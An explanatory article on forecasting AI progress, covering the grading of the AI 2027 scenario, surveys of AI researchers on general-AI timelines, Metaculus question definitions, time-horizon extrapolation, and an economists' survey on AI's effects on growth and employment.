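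The panel has also forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's summary of those forecasts left out important nuance. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. In July 2026 the institute concluded that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes what the results on questions taken from prediction markets mean. None of the forecasters tested on those questions, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market price they were given, and two forecasters who mostly repeat the same price will look equally skilled.

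### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group estimated how fast each quantity predicted for 2025 had progressed relative to the scenario. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

- **Software benchmark:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
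- **Money:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, though the scenario had companies reaching that figure in June.
- **Computing power:** Growth was mostly on pace, but the authors were very unsure about the size of the largest training run.
- **Research speed-up:** AI sped up AI research much less than the scenario said.

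The overall pace depends heavily on how the authors combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging by category instead gives 58 to 66%. The authors prefer the lower figures because they think computing power deserves less weight than it gets when every prediction counts equally, and because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of it can achieve. Their argument is reasonable, and it isn't self-serving, since it makes their scenario look less accurate, but an outside grader could have chosen 84% with equal confidence.

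The time-horizon prediction had two versions because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 of the pace in a central trajectory from the underlying model. The corrected version is a better test of the model, though readers saw the published graph.

One of the scenario's authors, replying to an assessment on the website Second Thoughts, explained that the low score of 17% for the research speed-up mainly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and much less the rate of improvement. The authors lowered that estimate because of a METR trial, published after they wrote the scenario, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In the same reply, the author explained that the 80% score for money was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario,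 and valuation, which was behind, so neither was at 80%.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract users in mid-2025, and that coding agents would become more autonomous but remain unreliable. Both predictions seem right. The authors also admitted some misses, including the size of the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months but was really closer to zero to two.

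These grades are much more subjective than the numerical ones because nobody specified in advance what would count as a failure. The authors called one correct prediction easy, the one about how companies train models to follow a written specification. A reader questioned another correct prediction, that companies would "frequently" update their models, because the scenario never defined "frequently". Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the grading, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Nobody had independent graders apply rules written in April 2025, though they might well have agreed with most of the verdicts.

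A scenario is also a different kind of forecast from a probability distribution. In the podcast episode AXRP *50* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. He and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but knew that each specific event might be unlikely. They didn't attach a probability to each prediction, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated the scenario was.

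### Correlated misses and unresolved questions

The misses on language-model benchmarks aren't separate pieces of evidence of bias, because the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament weren't independent. All of them became more likely if language models improved quickly, and anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed on all four. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but this treats the outcomes as independent and so overstates the evidence of bias.

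Repeated misses can add little evidence when their errors are correlated. By the formula for errors in a sum, the average of n errors with a correlation of r is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3. The 2022 results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. The surprises in later years are better evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate progress, because they involve other forecasters, models and dates.

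Statistical models have also underestimated progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the method behind Epoch's capability index would have forecast too little progress over the year before its publication. Extending a trend is hard to beat as a forecasting method when growth is steady, but it gives forecasts that are too low when growth speeds up.

People who make bold public claims, by contrast, have often overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews several such claims. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The review rates this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and none did. Well-known claims aren't a fair sample of forecasts, but these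 are a reason not to assume that the more aggressive forecast is always better.

Mistakes on narrow questions showed up quickly, in less than a year for MATH and less than three weeks for METR's time horizon, so forecasters had time to adjust. Broader predictions are harder to learn from, even when they cover only a year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes one forecaster's experience with both kinds. By early March, her January forecast of the 50% time horizon was clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a series of AI proofs, she decided she had been wrong, but then looked more closely and found the answer more ambiguous.

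LEAP's first broad question caused confusion before anything had resolved. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for 2030. The institute at first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) explained that this was wrong because someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% despite giving rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

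In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that research on when general AI will arrive still lacked resolved forecasts for judging calibration, which they listed as one of its main weaknesses. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

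## Why do forecasts of broad AI outcomes differ so much?

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive span about 90 years. Sarma and colleagues found that in early 2026 some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years, while Metaculus forecasters expected it around 2033. Researchers in a large earlier survey had given a date of 2047 when the question was worded one way and 2116 when it was worded another. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about AI, and some comes from differences in what people were forecasting.

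### Every task and every occupation

The survey dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor, which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

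For both questions, people had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Their combined answers gave the first milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap between the two milestones is puzzling because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, so the surgeon's occupation should be automatable too. The milestone for occupations should therefore come before the one for tasks, or soon after it.

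Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people predicted dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest case first could easily have led them to give a later date. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but this can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instruction to ignore adoption.

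The same survey has now run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its dates.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

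The gap has appeared in all four rounds, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Its size depends on which probability someone quotes. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. Portfolio notes that the round probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

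### How a survey turns answers into a date

Even forecasts of the same milestone vary with the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published figure of 2047, or 24 years, combines the two.

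Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date. The combined answer in 2022 was 37 years. In 2023, even the half of respondents whose question wording produced longer forecasts gave a shorter time than that, so the wording can't explain why the forecast moved earlier.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps that turn the answers into one curve, both of which involve judgment: fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers, then combining the distributions. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 50. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% after 110 years. A constant yearly chance that matches the 50-year answer reaches 50% after 155 years. The person gave no answer for either date, so the 45-year difference comes entirely from the choice of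 curve. This is a bigger problem for the question about occupations, because its 50% date in 2023 was 93 years away, far beyond the 50 years that the fixed-date version usually covered.

### What counts as general AI

An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), defined the same term, "high-level machine intelligence", less strictly, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that definition and still be worse than people at thousands of tasks.

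Metaculus uses lists of tests to define the AI being forecast. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a third definition.

| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and audio | No separate test |
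| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT math | At least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average | Better than a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Other conditions | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a complex model car, and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Commercially available, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor |
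| How it resolves | One system meets all the conditions | One system meets all the conditions | Most panelists agree that it exists |
| Forecast in 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates are from its question list in July. The four-year gap between them makes sense because only the second question requires a robot, and its Turing test is much harder than the first question's.

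A question that requires AI to pass several tests resolves when it passes the last one. Suppose AI systems will almost certainly pass three of the four tests by 2028 but have an even chance of passing the robot test by 2034. The forecast for "general AI" is then about 2034, and faster progress in conversation or programming won't change it. That date is a forecast of robotics, even if readers take it as a forecast of machine reasoning.

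The forecast date for passing all of several tests can be much later than the date for passing any one of them. If AI has a 50% chance of passing each of four independent tests by 2030, it has only about a 6% chance of passing all four by then. That chance would be higher if the results shared a common cause.

The condition that takes longest to meet may also have little to do with AI ability. The weaker question requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. Hobson worried that nobody would bother to run a Turing test, which is more realistic given that the Loebner competition was last held in 2019.

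Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts on platforms like Metaculus tend to give earlier dates than surveys because a question with clear resolution rules has to be narrower than the general idea, and narrower targets are easier to reach. That is probably right on average, since passing four tests is much easier than outperforming people at every task. But if one of the tests is neglected or very slow, the question could resolve after the arrival of what most people would call general AI.

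The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem by letting its panel decide, although panelists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Its date of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists and, assuming they would, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The researcher surveys' dates of 2042 and 2047 are unconditional, so they aren't directly comparable with 2050.

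A footnote in the institute's announcement gives a second definition, which describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition doesn't mention cost. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating one at the 90th percentile.

Different definitions can't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The institute's target leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, while the researcher survey includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper. The institute's target should therefore be easier to reach, yet its experts forecast a later date than the researchers did. The two groups may disagree about AI, or the panel vote may add a delay. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

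### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often call by the same name:

1. **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Deployment:** widely used products or ways of working include that ability.
3. **Social transformation:** AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

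For example, a computer scientist might predict general AI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

The researcher survey is about capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also includes a little deployment, since the system must be for sale. "Transformative AI", which some forecasters define as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, belongs to the last stage.

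The time between the stages is very uncertain. American factories began to use electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the two figures measure different things, because a person can use a chatbot on the day it launches while a company may take years to reorganise around it. Capable AI might also shorten the delay by helping with its own deployment, which electric motors couldn't do.

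The right stage to forecast depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when the capability exists, even if only one company has it. A government planning job retraining can usually wait for signs of deployment.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calculates dates for several capability milestones. An early one is an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Sarma and colleagues describe a later one, an AI at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

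The project has changed its model several times, but the basic calculation uses METR's time horizon in three steps:

1. Measure the current horizon and how quickly it doubles.
2. Choose the horizon that an AI would need to reach the milestone.
3. Count the doublings in between, and shorten the time to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

For example, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the milestone needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, which gives June 2029. The next table changes one assumption at a time. These are illustrations, not the project's own forecasts.

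| Assumption | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 37 | June 2029 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | 42 | November 2029 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 65 | October 2031 |
| Required horizon of one working month | 23 | April 2028 |
| Required horizon of ten working years | 51 | July 2030 |
| AI doubles the speed of research halfway through | 28 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 25 | June 2028 |

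METR's measurements help forecasters estimate the doubling time, but not how long a horizon the milestone requires. A forecaster could defend a horizon of a month or one of ten years, and that choice alone moves the forecast date by more than two years.

The project has changed its inputs in both directions. When it graded *AI 2027*, it lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, which moves the forecast dates later. Its April 2026 update used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, well below the seven months METR first reported, which moves the dates earlier. Forecasters also risk counting the same effect twice. If AI tools already help researchers extend the horizon, the recent doubling time includes some of that help, and a forecaster should add only the further speed-up.

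The best-known criticism concerns the last row of the table. The project's original model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this assumption had little support in METR's data and largely determined the model's result.

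The arithmetic shows why it matters so much. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon would therefore become infinite in September 2029, whatever length the milestone required. The starting point also has little effect. If today's horizon were a hundred times shorter, at less than two minutes, it would reach 2,000 hours only about eight months later, compared with 27 months later under a constant doubling time.

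The project accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended accelerating growth. It argued that an AI able to do everything people can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are good reasons to expect horizon growth to accelerate at some point, but they don't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate, and the forecast depends on both.

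### Economists and three speeds of progress

Forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a forecast of the technology with a forecast of how the economy will respond. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

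Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish research that would have taken years in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

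An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not companies were using it. Participants estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The economists then forecast growth overall and under each scenario. The median economist expected US economic growth in the five years to 2030 to average 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The overall forecast was 2.5%, which equals the average of the three figures weighted by the probabilities of the scenarios.

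| Median forecast of yearly growth | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid progress | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with rapid progress, no group's median came close to the 30% growth that some writers on transformative AI discuss. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, and they gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

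The economists expected larger effects on work. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was about 62% in early 2026. For 2050, the median economist forecast 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. In the current adult population of about 270 million, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people.

The survey may have made the forecasts too conservative. Its website displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on that data. Most of the economists they invited didn't take part, and those who did were younger and less often cited than the rest, but reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference.

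### How much depends on the scenario?

If someone could learn today which scenario will happen, how much uncertainty about growth would remain? The law of total variance answers this by splitting the variance of an outcome into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance of the scenario averages

Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and expects average growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. Within each scenario, growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, because of recessions, wars and everything else that affects an economy. The overall average is

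0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.5%

and the variance of the scenario averages is

0.4 × (2 − 2.5)² + 0.4 × (2.5 − 2.5)² + 0.2 × (3.5 − 2.5)² = 0.3

The variance within each scenario is 1² = 1 and the variance between scenarios is 0.3, so the total is 1.3. The choice of scenario therefore accounts for 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%, of the variance. Knowing the scenario would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.14 points to 1.

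All of this describes one person's uncertainty. Disagreement is a difference between people's forecasts, and either can exist without the other. Two economists who both give the forecast above are very uncertain but agree completely. If instead one is sure that growth will be 2% and the other is sure it will be 3%, neither is uncertain, and all the variance in their combined forecast comes from their disagreement.

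The law of total variance can also separate disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters each have a variance of 1.3, but one expects average growth of 2.2% and the other 2.8%. Each expectation is 0.3 points from the midpoint, so disagreement adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. Their combined forecast has a variance of 1.39, and disagreement accounts for 6% of it.

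### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues applied both splits to the economists' forecasts, which gives four parts.

| Share of the total variance | Growth, late 2020s | Growth, late 2040s | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
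| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty that individual economists admit to. Almost all of the variance that comes from disagreement between them is about what AI would do to the economy, not how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI and much less about economics.

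The survey's simpler figures support the same conclusion. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since the typical economist thought rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts ran from 2% to 3%, a range nearly eight times as wide.

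The result therefore depends on economists expecting AI to have a modest effect. For people who think rapid progress would raise growth to 30%, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by almost four points, so disagreement about the scenario would matter a lot.

The method also understates disagreement about AI, partly because participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to merge slow and moderate progress. The merged calculation can't count disagreement over slow versus moderate progress as disagreement about the scenario. The economists disagreed a great deal about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. In the invented example, merging the two lowers the scenario's share of the variance from 23% to 19%.

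Economists may also interpret "rapid" differently, with one imagining AI that barely meets the description and another imagining AI far beyond it. If they forecast different growth rates as a result, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations mostly described similar departures from the scenario, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

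The 2050 forecasts have a more serious problem because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists could agree that AI progress will be slow until 2030, while one expects it to stay slow and the other expects AI to surpass people at most tasks by 2040. Their 2050 forecasts would differ because of their views on AI, but the calculation would again count the difference as economic. The results for the late 2020s are better evidence of how much of the disagreement is economic.

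A comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which answered similar questions in February 2026, provides some support. The panel's members thought rapid progress was more likely than the economic survey's participants did, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.
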